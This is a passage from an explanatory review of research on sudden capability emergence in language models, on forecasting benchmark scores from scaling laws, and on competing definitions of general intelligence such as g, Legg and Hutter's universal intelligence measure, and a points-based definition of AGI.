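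Nanda and colleagues could define these measures only because they had already reverse-engineered the finished network. Their network was also trained on the same few thousand examples thousands of times. But gradual preparation can happen without memorising first. *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025) describes networks that are trained on each example only once and at first perform poorly on both training and test examples. They too build up useful internal features before they suddenly master the task.

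### Induction heads in language models

Researchers have also found a sudden change in models that learn from ordinary text. In a transformer, each attention head controls which earlier tokens the model draws on when it processes the current one. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) studies a pair of heads that together continue repeated patterns. The first head copies information about each token into the position after it. The second, called the induction head, uses that information to find a token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one, and makes the model more likely to predict that token again.

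Olsson and colleagues illustrate the effect with the opening of *Harry Potter*, where the name "Dursleys" recurs and takes several tokens. Once the heads had formed, the model was much better at predicting the end of the name. But it was worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" measures how much a model learns from its context by comparing its loss on the 500th token of a passage with its loss on the 50th. The gap was below 0.15 until the model had trained on about 2.5 billion tokens. By 5 billion tokens it was about 0.4, and it stayed there for the rest of training. A gap of 0.4 means the model typically gives the right token about 1.5 times as much probability late in the passage as early on. Induction heads formed during the same period, and the change was large enough to leave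 a visible bump in the average loss.

Several experiments suggest that induction heads cause the improvement. One-layer models never showed it, as expected if two heads have to work in sequence. When Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that one layer was enough, one-layer models improved too, and deeper models improved earlier than before. In small models made only of attention layers, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all the benefit of context. For large models, the evidence is mainly that the heads and the improvement appear at the same time, and with only about 15 snapshots per training run, that timing is imprecise. Something else, such as learning to pass information between layers, could have caused both.

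This jump would not appear on a chart that compares finished models by size. After the change, the gap was about the same in models of many sizes, and a large model goes through the change in the first 1 or 2% of its training. Every finished model with more than one layer has already gone through it. An abrupt change in training can show up as a jump between models only if some of them finish training before they reach it.

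### Many steps that add up to a smooth curve

If models learn in steps, why does the average loss fall so smoothly? Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, propose an answer based on three assumptions:

1. Predicting text requires a large number of separate skills and pieces of knowledge, which they call quanta. A model has either learned a given quantum or not.
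2. Some quanta reduce the loss more than others, and models learn the most useful ones first. Larger models get further down the list.
3. How often the quanta are needed follows a power law, so a few are needed constantly and most are needed rarely.

As a toy case, suppose that skill number $k$ adds $1/k^2$ to the loss until the model learns it. A model with no skills then has a loss of about 1.645.

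| Skills learned | Loss removed by the latest skill | Loss left |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.645 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.095 |
| 20 | 0.0025 | 0.049 |
| 100 | 0.0001 | 0.010 |

Each skill arrives whole, yet after the first few the steps are too small to see, and the loss left is close to $1/n$ after $n$ skills. More generally, if the model needs skill $k$ with a frequency proportional to $k^{-(\alpha+1)}$, and each skill saves the same amount whenever it is needed, then

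$$L_n - L_\infty \propto n^{-\alpha}$$

The toy case has $\alpha = 1$. If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, the number of skills grows in proportion to model size, and the loss follows a power law in parameters with the same exponent. Real language models have a much smaller exponent. Michaud and colleagues measured 0.083 for Pythia, a family of models EleutherAI released for research. This is close to the 0.076 that Kaplan and colleagues found.

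"The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" tested the idea by training small networks on 500 sparse parity tasks at once, some of which came up far more often than others. The loss on each task stayed flat and then dropped, at different times for different tasks, while the average loss fell smoothly. This shows that many jumps can together produce a scaling law when the data have the right structure.

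It is less certain that ordinary text has that structure. The Pythia models' loss dropped sharply at one particular model size for a few tokens, but for most it improved at several sizes. Michaud and colleagues suggest that predicting those tokens takes many quanta, each of which helps a little. That may be so, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because enough small steps can approximate any smooth curve. They say their riskiest assumption is probably that models learn everything in discrete units, and grant that a smooth process might be the simpler explanation. The sharp drops could also be noise, since they had only one training run for each model size.

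"The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" looked for quanta directly. It took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted well and grouped them by which parameters mattered for each prediction. Many groups made sense, including one for continuing a numbered sequence. The theory predicted that group sizes would fall off with an exponent of 1.08. The measured exponent was 1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2, so this is weak support for the theory.

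Later work has kept the idea of separate skills but questioned the order in which models learn them. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) finds that the quantization model accurately predicts how loss falls as parameters are added, but usually predicts that loss falls more slowly over training steps than it does. Its proposed alternative, the Domino model, seems to match published results better. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites recent work that split language models' loss by groups of examples and found breakthroughs that the average had concealed.

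Under the quantization model, a benchmark score climbs gradually if the questions draw on skills from all over the list. It jumps if they all depend on one missing skill, or on several that models learn together, because models then start answering them correctly at about the same time. This would explain the steep rises on multiple-choice tests that all-or-nothing grading does not explain.

### When the outcome depends on luck

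Charts of emergent abilities usually show one training run per model size. Another run at the same size could have turned out differently, because each run starts from a random seed, a number that sets the model's starting values and the order of its training examples. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits, using 200 seeds at each model size, and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the results fell into two clusters, with some models doing well and others failing.

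As the models got larger, the most common result jumped from failure to success, but the share of runs that succeeded rose more gradually. Suppose 20% of runs succeed at one size, 50% at the next and 80% at the largest. A researcher who trains one model of each size has a 64% chance of seeing a clean jump from failure to success, and the size at which it seems to happen depends on luck. The researcher also has a 20% chance of seeing a larger model fail where a smaller one succeeded. On a counting task, Zhao and colleagues found ranges of size over which the average score fell although the average among successful runs did not. Variation between runs is therefore a second possible explanation for U-shaped curves, besides a distractor in the task.

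The two clusters remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced exact match with a continuous measure of loss, so the scoring rule did not create them. No model succeeded below a minimum size, and successful runs appeared suddenly at three layers in one series of models and at two attention heads per layer in another. This threshold was well below the size at which most runs succeeded.

Training a large language model 200 times would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues instead took two finished models from the Qwen2.5 family, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, and reset the last attention layer and the output layer to random values. Then they trained 80 copies on a mixture of news text and exam questions from MMLU. When MMLU made up 5% of the mixture, nearly all copies of the smaller model scored close to zero. At 10%, their scores split into two clusters, and above 20%, every copy scored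 about as well as guessing or better. No copy of the larger model fell into the low cluster at 10%.

The copies that scored near zero fell far below the 25% expected from guessing because they did not give valid multiple-choice answers. The sudden gain therefore came mostly from learning the answer format, which every question requires. The copies also shared nearly all their parameters, so this experiment is weaker evidence about the role of luck than 80 full training runs would be.

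In another experiment, which rule a model learned depended on chance. Zhao and colleagues trained small transformers to turn statements into questions, using examples that fitted both the correct rule of English grammar and a cruder rule based on word order. With three layers, most models scored around 70% on sentences where the two rules gave different answers. With six layers, most scored 100% by consistently applying the correct rule, but some scored zero because they consistently applied the cruder one.

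### Finding where to look

In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for the same randomness in full training runs. They used copies of Pythia models that the developers had saved at intervals during training. The models had 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds for each size. One test gave a model the numbers 1 to 9 followed by 1 to 8, and checked whether it predicted 9 next. Some of the smaller models never learned to do this. All the models with 160 or 410 million parameters did, but at widely varying points in training. Larger models learned it earlier on average.

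When the ability arrived, the probability of the right answer rose sharply between one saved copy of the model and the next. Over the same interval, certain attention heads went from spreading their attention almost evenly to concentrating it on a few relevant tokens. To test whether this caused the jump, Baherwani and colleagues imposed the later copy's attention patterns on the earlier one. Doing this for just 16 heads recovered most of the improvement, so the rest of the earlier copy's network could evidently already use the right information once the heads supplied it. However, the two copies were usually only 1,000 steps apart in training runs of 143,000 steps, so the experiment does not show that anyone could have brought the ability out much earlier.

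Other experiments suggest that such patterns take so long to learn because the model has to find which parts of the input matter. Baherwani and colleagues trained small transformers on a task in which each output bit was the parity of certain input bits. With 8 input bits, the models could learn any version. With 32, they learned almost nothing in 10,000 steps unless each output depended on a single bit or on all of them. On a second task, in which the relevant tokens always sat next to each other, longer inputs still produced longer plateaus, and with the longest inputs the models made no progress. But when the researchers nudged the models' attention towards the relevant tokens, the plateau shrank to about 100 steps at every input length.

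Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* that, in a simplified model, the time until an induction head forms grows with the square of the context length. Doubling the context therefore makes the wait about four times as long.

More attention heads also sped up learning. Baherwani and colleagues think each head may have a separate chance of learning the pattern, so a model with more heads is more likely to learn it early. If so, larger models may acquire some skills sooner because they have more chances to learn them, even when a smaller model has enough capacity.

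### From small models to the frontier

GPT-3 has more than 400 times as many parameters as the largest model in the Pythia experiments, and the tasks were elementary. Baherwani and colleagues call it an open question whether their findings extend to larger models and more sophisticated abilities. None of these experiments used a current frontier model or included the reinforcement learning that developers now add after training on text.

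The basic mechanism probably carries over to frontier models, since they still rely heavily on attention, and induction heads have formed in models of many sizes. It is less clear how much the random seed affects which skills a frontier model learns. Larger models learned any given skill more consistently, so a skill that depends on the seed in a small model may be nearly certain in a large one. But the seed might still matter for skills that a frontier model can only just learn. Checking this would mean repeating the most expensive training runs several times with different seeds.

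Broad abilities are also likely to arrive less suddenly than narrow ones. Even in the copying task, different prompts became solvable at different points in training. Writing a working program takes far more skills than copying a list, and a model that acquires them one by one will improve in small steps. But if a model lacks only one of the skills it needs, as the Qwen models lacked the answer format, one more step in training could improve its performance a great deal.

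### Whether these are phase transitions

Many researchers call these sudden changes phase transitions. In physics, the term means a qualitative change in a large system when a condition such as temperature passes a threshold. In a first-order transition, such as boiling, a property like density jumps, and the two phases can coexist. In a second-order transition, the property that marks the new phase grows continuously from zero. A transition gets sharper as the system grows, but it is perfectly sharp only in an infinitely large system.

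Some small networks come close to meeting this standard. Barak and colleagues studied an idealised network that learns sparse parity. They proved that as the problem gets larger, the fraction of the time before success that it spends with an error of at least 49% approaches 100%. Grokking may qualify too. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (Hong and Hong, 2025) reports that the physicists Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel derived a function for a two-layer network that has one minimum for memorising and another for the general rule. The network jumps when the second minimum becomes more stable than the first, as in a first-order transition.

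For language models, "phase transition" is still an analogy. Olsson and colleagues use it tentatively when they compare the formation of induction heads to melting ice. The two clusters that Zhao and colleagues found resemble two phases existing side by side, and in a small physical system the odds of finding either phase also shift gradually. But to show that a language model goes through a phase transition in the strict sense, a study would have to identify what corresponds to the system's size and show that the change sharpens as it grows, and none of these language-model studies does that.

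The comparison with freezing water can also mislead, because water at a given pressure freezes at a fixed temperature, while the point at which a model acquires a skill varies with the random seed, the architecture and the training data.

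## Whether abilities can be predicted before they appear

An ability that appears abruptly, and at a different time in each training run, can still be predicted. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) predicted when each of 30 small transformers would become able to continue repeated patterns. The models had identical settings, so a forecast based only on settings would have been the same for all of them. The induction head that continues the patterns relies on a partner head that forms first, and the order in which the models formed partner heads almost exactly matched the order in which they acquired the ability (rank correlation 0.977). The predictions typically came 975 steps, or about 15% of training, before the ability appeared.

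The warning sign can appear without the ability. Howe also built an artificial language in which the partner head was useful for other reasons, and trained ten models that could not acquire the ability. The partner head formed in all ten. Howe removed these false alarms by adding a second condition based on how the mechanism works, so the method requires someone who already understands the mechanism. Howe claims success only for small models.

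Gradual progress can still take people by surprise. Suppose the best model answers 7% of a test's questions correctly, and the odds of a correct answer double every four months. The best score will be 38% after one year and 83% after two. The score rose by 3.4 percentage points in the four months before it reached 7%, so someone who assumed it would keep rising at that rate would expect 17% after one year and 27% after two.

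### Predicting the loss, then the score

When Wei answered his critics, he knew of no substantial evidence that smooth metrics could predict scores on exact-match or multiple-choice tests. Many researchers have since tried an approach he described. They use smaller models to predict a large model's loss, then use the relationship between loss and score to predict the large model's score on a task.

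The first step, predicting loss, now works very well when the training method is fixed. *Skaling* (2026) took an existing collection of training runs and fitted a new formula to those that used less compute. The formula predicted the loss of the 112 runs that used the most compute with an average error of 0.6%. The standard formula, which adds a term for parameters to a term for training text, had almost four times that error.

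Forecasts that start from very small models are more fragile. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, fitted scaling laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested them on one with 268 million. The result depended on how thoroughly they tuned the hyperparameters, settings such as how far each training step moves the parameters. They could not get a usable law by trying 4 or 16 combinations at each size, but they got an accurate one with 256. However, when they repeated the fit on independent samples of runs and extended the curves much further, the curves levelled off at very different losses. Forecasts that far from the data therefore mostly reflect a guess about where the loss stops falling.

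For the second step, researchers usually fit an S-shaped curve that rises from chance to a ceiling. On a test with four options, it could be

$$\text{score} = 0.25 + \frac{0.75}{1 + e^{k(L-m)}}$$

where $L$ is the loss, $m$ is the loss at which the score is halfway between chance and perfect, and $k$ sets the steepness. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) spells out the two assumptions behind such curves: the average loss contains all the information needed to predict the score, and the curve has the right shape.

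A steep curve also magnifies errors from the first step. If $k$ is 10 and $m$ is 1.9, a 0.6% error in the loss near the midpoint changes the predicted score by about 2 percentage points, and a 3.5% error changes it by about 12. In *Skaling*'s tests, the standard formula made errors of that size on models with a near-optimal balance of parameters and training text.

### The forecast of GPT-4's coding ability

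OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains an early and influential forecast of this kind, though it skipped the loss and predicted coding performance directly from computation. The test was HumanEval, a set of short programming problems in Python. OpenAI estimated how often smaller models solved each problem, took the logarithm of each pass rate and averaged over problems. The average followed a power law in training computation, $C$:

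$$-\text{average of } \log(\text{pass rate}) = \alpha C^{-k}$$

OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups according to how well smaller models did on them. It registered its forecasts before GPT-4 finished training, using only information available before training began. It based them on models that had used at most a thousandth of GPT-4's computation. The forecast for the third-easiest group was very accurate, and four of the others were almost as good. GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

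A thousandfold extrapolation is impressive, but the smaller models could already solve these problems occasionally. A model that solves a problem once in 200 attempts will probably fail a test that allows one attempt, yet it will succeed about five times in 1,000 attempts. Repeated attempts can therefore reveal a trend that an ordinary score hides, provided the model sometimes succeeds. OpenAI restricted the forecast to problems that every model it used had solved at least once.

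The average logarithm also differs from the headline score, which is the average pass rate, so someone could forecast it well and still get the score wrong. If a model solves one problem 90% of the time and another 1% of the time, its average pass rate is 45.5%. Averaging the logarithms of the two rates and converting back gives 9.5%, because the harder problem weighs much more heavily.

Later studies have forecast task scores both directly and in two steps, by predicting the loss first. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes a two-step method that uses small models with about 1% of the target model's computation. It predicts the loss on the task's correct answers, which is more closely related to the final score than the loss on general text. But *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) found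 that direct forecasts were more accurate when both kinds were fitted to models trained with up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOPs and tested on larger ones. In one case, a two-step curve fitted the existing models better than a direct curve but predicted the larger ones less accurately, so a close fit to past results is weak evidence that a forecast will hold.

### When every small model is guessing

The second step fails if every available model still scores at chance. Suppose two curves have the form above and the same steepness, $k = 10$, but midpoints at losses of 1.9 and 1.5.

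| Loss | Score if the midpoint is 1.9 | Score if the midpoint is 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.6 | 25.1% | 25.0% |
| 2.4 | 25.5% | 25.0% |
| 2.0 | 45.2% | 25.5% |
| 1.7 | 91.1% | 33.9% |

A developer whose best model has a loss of 2.4 cannot tell which curve is right, because the curves are too close together there. On a test of 1,000 questions, luck typically moves a guesser's score by about 1.4 percentage points, far more than the difference between the curves. At a loss of 1.7, the curves are 57 points apart, so the developer could not predict a future model's score even if they knew its exact loss.

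Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found a way to get information out of models that are still guessing. Fine-tuning is extra training on examples of a particular task. It allows weaker models to do the task, and the more examples they get, the weaker the models that succeed. Snell and colleagues use this pattern to estimate when a model will succeed without fine-tuning:

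1. They take copies of a model with 3 billion parameters, saved at different points in training, that do little or no better than guessing.
2. They fine-tune these copies on different amounts of task data.
3. They estimate how the loss at which performance starts to rise, $E$, depends on the number of examples, $D$, using the formula $E(D) = k(\log D)^{\alpha} + C$.
4. They extend this curve down to the few examples that fit in a prompt. The result is the loss at which an ordinary model should start to do better than chance.

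They checked the forecasts against models with 7 and 13 billion parameters from the same family, OpenLLaMA. The tests were MMLU, GSM8K (maths word problems), CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) and CoLA (grammatical judgement). All four forecasts came within 0.1 of the true loss threshold, and many were much closer.

To see how much warning this gave, Snell and colleagues withheld the later copies of the small model. They could still locate the threshold for MMLU when the first successful model needed 4.3 times as much computation as the best model they used. The factor was 3.9 for GSM8K, 2.3 for CoLA and 1.9 for CommonsenseQA. These forecasts used models that could barely do the tasks, if at all, but they gave much less warning than OpenAI's coding forecast.

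An error of 0.1 in the loss also amounts to an error of nearly a factor of three in model size. This conversion comes from Snell and colleagues' forecast for APPS, a difficult programming test on which Meta's LLaMA 2 models scored below 0.2%. They predicted that performance would start to rise when the loss was 0.15 lower than that of the largest model, which has 70 billion parameters. They estimated that this would take about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. They could not check the forecast because LLaMA 2 has no larger model.

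*Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) gets useful data from weak models by giving them hints of varying strength. It uses the smallest models in a family to fit one formula relating accuracy to computation and the amount of hinting. Setting the amount of hinting to zero in that formula then gives a forecast for larger models.

Its tests leave out cases in which every model scores zero without hints, so they cannot measure how often the method wrongly predicts success. Snell and colleagues' main tests have the same weakness, because they chose tasks that larger models could already do. Someone preparing for a dangerous ability needs to know whether it will arrive, as well as when. To test whether a method can predict this, researchers need cases in which the ability never appears, as with Howe's ten models.

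### Forecasting from many families of models

A single model family often has only three to five models, too few to show the shape of a steep rise in ability. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, pooled 77 public models from 21 families. They summarised each model's results on standard benchmarks in three numbers, and compared models by these rather than by training computation because some families get more ability from the same amount of computation. Within a family, each number rises by a roughly constant amount each time training computation doubles, so the numbers can serve as a measure of scale.

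Ruan and colleagues then fitted S-shaped curves to the scores of 47 weaker models and used them to predict the scores of 30 stronger ones. They tested four tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent: three-digit subtraction, two-digit multiplication, unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. For the arithmetic tasks, they removed GSM8K from the standard benchmarks to avoid making the forecast too easy. The scores rose steeply but smoothly. Scores only slightly better than chance were often enough to predict where the rise would occur, and the forecasts were much more accurate than forecasts based on computation alone.

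They also published their formulas in May 2024 and tested them that September on 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters. The forecasts held up well. This is stronger evidence than a fit to existing results, because nobody could have adjusted the formulas to match models that had not come out.

These forecasts predict some of a model's scores from its other scores. Ruan and colleagues could predict how GPT-4 would do on tests of agents, which take many actions in a row, because its scores on standard benchmarks were already known. To forecast a model before anyone trains it, they would first have to predict those benchmark scores from the amount of computation planned for its training, and that relationship holds only within a family of models. Their results show that a steep rise on one task can closely follow a model's general progress, but not how soon that progress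 will come.

### Why a better loss can leave the score unclear

Multiple-choice tests pose a further problem, because whether a model answers correctly also depends on how it divides probability among the wrong options. Suppose a model gives the right option a probability of 40%. It answers correctly if the other three options have 20% each, but incorrectly if one of them has all of the remaining 60%.

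In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024), Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues tested how closely different ways of scoring each question followed training computation, using five model families and twelve benchmarks. On ARC Challenge, a test of science questions, the log-probability of the right answer had a correlation above 0.75 with computation for about 90% of the questions. The right answer's share of the probability given to all the options had a correlation that high for only 40%. Accuracy followed computation even less closely.

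The Brier score did not restore the lost predictability. Three of the researchers behind this result had argued in 2023 that using this score made LaMDA's apparent jumps disappear. Forecasters can take less from that argument now, because scores can change without a jump and still be hard to predict.

Averaging over many questions does not solve the problem either. Moving probability from one wrong option to another changes accuracy only if one of them is likely enough to compete with the right answer, so the shifts do not cancel out. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest forecasting the probability of every wrong option on every question. That would be difficult, because the probability on the wrong options varied by several orders of magnitude even when the right answer had the same probability.

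A simple relationship between loss and score is less common than the successful forecasts might suggest. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study. After they transformed the loss, the score improved along a straight line on only 18 of the tasks (39%). On the rest, it got worse with scale, changed direction, fluctuated too much, showed no trend or suddenly jumped.

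Some of the other 61% may still be predictable. Lourie, Hu and Cho count a sudden S-shaped rise as irregular, but Ruan and colleagues forecast several such rises. The percentage also comes from one set of models and might differ in another. CommonsenseQA scores went up and down in one project but followed a clean trend in a second, which differed in details such as the number of answer options. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the second project found no trend because its models covered too narrow a range of losses. The first project's models covered a wider range, which made the gradual improvement easier to see.

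The text used to measure the loss can reverse a comparison between models. When the researchers measured the loss on web text, models trained on the RedPajama dataset seemed to improve sooner on CoQA, a test of conversational question-answering, than models trained on the C4 dataset. The order switched when they measured the loss on computer code.

Du and colleagues found that the relationship between loss and performance holds across model sizes. "Small-Scale Experiments" reports that it also holds across architectures but breaks down if the training data change. This seriously limits forecasts of the next generation of models, since developers often improve the data as well as adding computation. Luck can also matter. Baherwani and colleagues found that models with the same design can acquire a skill at very different times, or not at all, so a forecast for one training run should be a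 probability.

The average score on many benchmarks may be easier to predict than the score on any one of them. In the earlier study of 46 tasks, Gadre and colleagues reported clearer trends when they combined dozens of results. If averages are easier to predict, a developer might forecast the next model's general level fairly well without knowing which new tasks it will be able to do.

### How well people have forecast progress

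People who forecast AI scores by date have to predict how ability grows with scale, how quickly developers will increase computation and improve their methods, and whether AI will start to speed up its own development. As *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out, nobody can build a track record of predicting when artificial general intelligence will arrive, so the best check on forecasters is their accuracy on nearer-term questions with clear answers.

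In mid-2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning, asked professional forecasters to predict the best future scores on MMLU and on MATH, a set of difficult mathematics problems. Progress was much faster than they expected, and they had considered MATH scores as high as the actual results very unlikely. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), forecasters also underestimated progress in Steinhardt's follow-up contest for 2023.

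Accounts differ on who did worst. "Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis" reports that the largest misses came from superforecasters on the Hypermind platform, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. Steinhardt's own predictions and those of the crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, were the best calibrated. *The AI Risk Spectrum*, however, says that experts underestimated progress even more than the forecasters did. These accounts may describe different groups or different rounds of the contest. Machine-learning researchers had improved by the second year, while superforecasters still underestimated progress.

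These misses look more like the result of underestimating a trend than of a series of jumps. If a single advance had caused the first miss, forecasters who then raised their expectations should have tended to predict too much progress in the next round. Instead, the researchers became better calibrated and the superforecasters still predicted too little. Forecasters could also have made large errors on a smooth curve, as in the example of the score that starts at 7%. Or they could have correctly judged how ability grows with scale but underestimated how soon developers would build larger models.

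The evidence is thin, though, because the contests covered few benchmarks over about two years. A score checked once a year looks the same whether it rose a little each month or all at once with a single model. Telling these apart would require comparing the gain from every release between checks with the earlier rate of progress.

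## Whether general intelligence is one quantity

Every forecast so far has been of a score on a particular test or group of tests. Asking how smart AI will become is asking about something that underlies those scores, which makes sense only if it exists and can be measured as a quantity. Psychologists have argued since 1904 about whether people have such a quantity. Researchers have proposed several quantities as definitions of machine intelligence, and these can rank the same two systems in opposite orders.

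### What correlated test scores show

The psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests seem to have little in common. He proposed that a single general ability, which he called g, explains this pattern. Later research has confirmed the pattern many times. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, put the average correlation between people's scores on different tests at 0.45 to 0.50, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship and 0 is none.

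A simple way to calculate g is to find the weighted sum of test scores that captures as much as possible of the variation between people. If there are $n$ tests and each pair has the same correlation $r$, the share it captures is

$$\frac{1 + (n-1)\,r}{n}$$

With ten tests and a correlation of 0.5 between each pair, a general factor accounts for 55% of the variation in scores. In real human data it usually accounts for 40 to 50%, so at least half of the variation comes from something else.

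Krakauer (2026) notes in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that the statistic g predicts job performance, educational attainment and health, and that values of g from independently designed sets of tests correlate above 0.95. But he separates the statistic from the claim that a single capacity in the mind produces it. In 1916 Godfrey Thomson showed that test scores could correlate without such a capacity. Suppose people have 100 small, unrelated abilities and each test draws on a random 50 of them. Two tests will share about 25 abilities, so their scores will correlate at about 0.5, even though nobody has a general ability. Correlations could also arise if abilities help each other develop, as when reading improves vocabulary and a larger vocabulary makes reading easier.

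If one capacity drives all the scores, improving it should raise all of them, including scores on tests nobody has written yet. If the tests merely overlap, an improvement will raise only the scores that depend on what improved.

A general factor also describes how members of a group differ, not how able the group is, so a collection of very weak programs could have a strong general factor. Ilić and Gignac point out that "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) usually means a level of ability, roughly the human one, whereas g appears among people at every level.

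### Adding up performance across environments

Another approach is to define intelligence as success at many tasks and add up the results. Someone then has to decide how much each task counts.

| | First task | Second task | Total with weights 0.7 and 0.3 | Total with weights 0.3 and 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.69 | 0.41 |
| Agent B | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.52 | 0.68 |

Agent A has the higher weighted score whenever the first task gets more than about 55% of the weight. The weights matter because each agent is better at one of the two tasks. A third agent that scored 0.95 and 0.85 would outscore both under any weights.

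Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who proposed the best-known formal measure in *Universal Intelligence* (2007), tried to avoid picking tasks by including every environment that a computer program could produce. The measure scores an agent's policy, π, which is its rule for choosing actions:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\nu} 2^{-K(\nu)}\, V_{\nu}^{\pi}$$

Here $V_{\nu}^{\pi}$ is the agent's expected reward in environment $\nu$, on a scale from 0 to 1. $K(\nu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, so simpler environments count for more. Legg and Hutter justify this weighting by Occam's razor, the principle that people should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) approves of judging intelligence by decisions in a wide range of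 environments but rejects this justification for the weights.

The length of a program also depends on the language it is written in (technically, the reference machine that runs it). Suppose the two tasks in the table are environments whose shortest programs take 3 and 5 bits in one language. Their weights are then 1/8 and 1/32, and together they add 0.119 to A's total and 0.075 to B's. If a second language makes the lengths 5 and 3 bits, they add 0.053 to A's total and 0.113 to B's.

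The choice of language matters here because even a ten-bit difference in program length changes an environment's weight by a factor of 1,024. In many other areas of computer science it hardly matters, because a translator of fixed length can convert programs from one language to another. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove that the choice can drastically change an agent's score. AIXI, a theoretical agent designed by Hutter, gets the highest possible score when its own assumptions use the same reference machine as the measure. They construct another machine for the measure that puts almost all the weight on one environment, which responds only to the agent's first action. If that action is the one AIXI would choose, the reward is 0 forever, and otherwise it is 1 forever. AIXI's score is then close to 0, while an agent that starts with any other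 action scores close to 1. For any policy that a computer can carry out, including doing nothing, there is also a machine on which it scores almost as high as any agent can.

A defender could reply that these machines are contrived. Leike and Hutter agree that they should count as unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural machine. A 2010 attempt compared machines by how easily they simulate each other, but it turned out to have no solution. Requiring a short translator to some standard machine does not help either, because someone still has to choose the standard.

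Leike and Hutter also prove that for every policy there is an environment that rewards exactly what that policy does and punishes the alternatives. So no agent can do better than another in some computable environments without doing worse in others. The third agent in the example, which beats A and B on both tasks, must do worse than each of them in some other environment. Any ranking over all environments therefore depends on how the environments are weighted. But people care about a much smaller range of environments, and one agent may still be better in all of those.

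The measure is also hard to turn into a practical test, because a computer can only approach the true value by calculating for longer and longer (Legg and Veness, 2011, *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*).

### Learning speed and the human profile

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. According to Krakauer's summary, Chollet objects that ordinary benchmarks measure skill, which developers can produce with enough training data. Suppose two programs both win 80% of their games at an unfamiliar board game, one after 10 practice games and the other after 10 million. Their scores are equal, but by Chollet's definition the first program is far more intelligent.

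This measure captures something that test scores miss, though it also needs a range of tasks. It adjusts for what a system knew beforehand and how much it practised. To compare a language model with a person, someone would have to measure a vast body of training text on the same scale as schooling and whatever people inherit through evolution.

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, use people as the standard instead, defining AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. To test for it, they adapt psychologists' tests of ten broad abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a widely used account of human abilities based on a century of factor analysis. Each ability is worth 10 points, and a total of 100 means AGI.

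| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

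GPT-5 scored at least as high as GPT-4 on every ability, so no set of weights could put GPT-4 ahead. But how close GPT-5 came to the human standard depends heavily on the weights. It would score 97% if only knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics counted, and 27% if only the three kinds of memory did.

The underlying theory does not determine whether the weights should be equal. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) distinguishes the theory, which psychologists developed independently of any claim about AI, from AI researchers' decisions about which abilities to include, how to adapt the tests and how much each should count. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) traces the ten abilities to an earlier list of sixteen, from which Hendrycks and colleagues dropped six physical or sensory ones, such as smell and touch. *Taming the Centaur(s)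 with LAPITHS* (2026) starts from the same theory but gives half the total to sensory and motor ability. On that formula, a program with perfect marks for reasoning and language but no ability to sense or move would score 50%.

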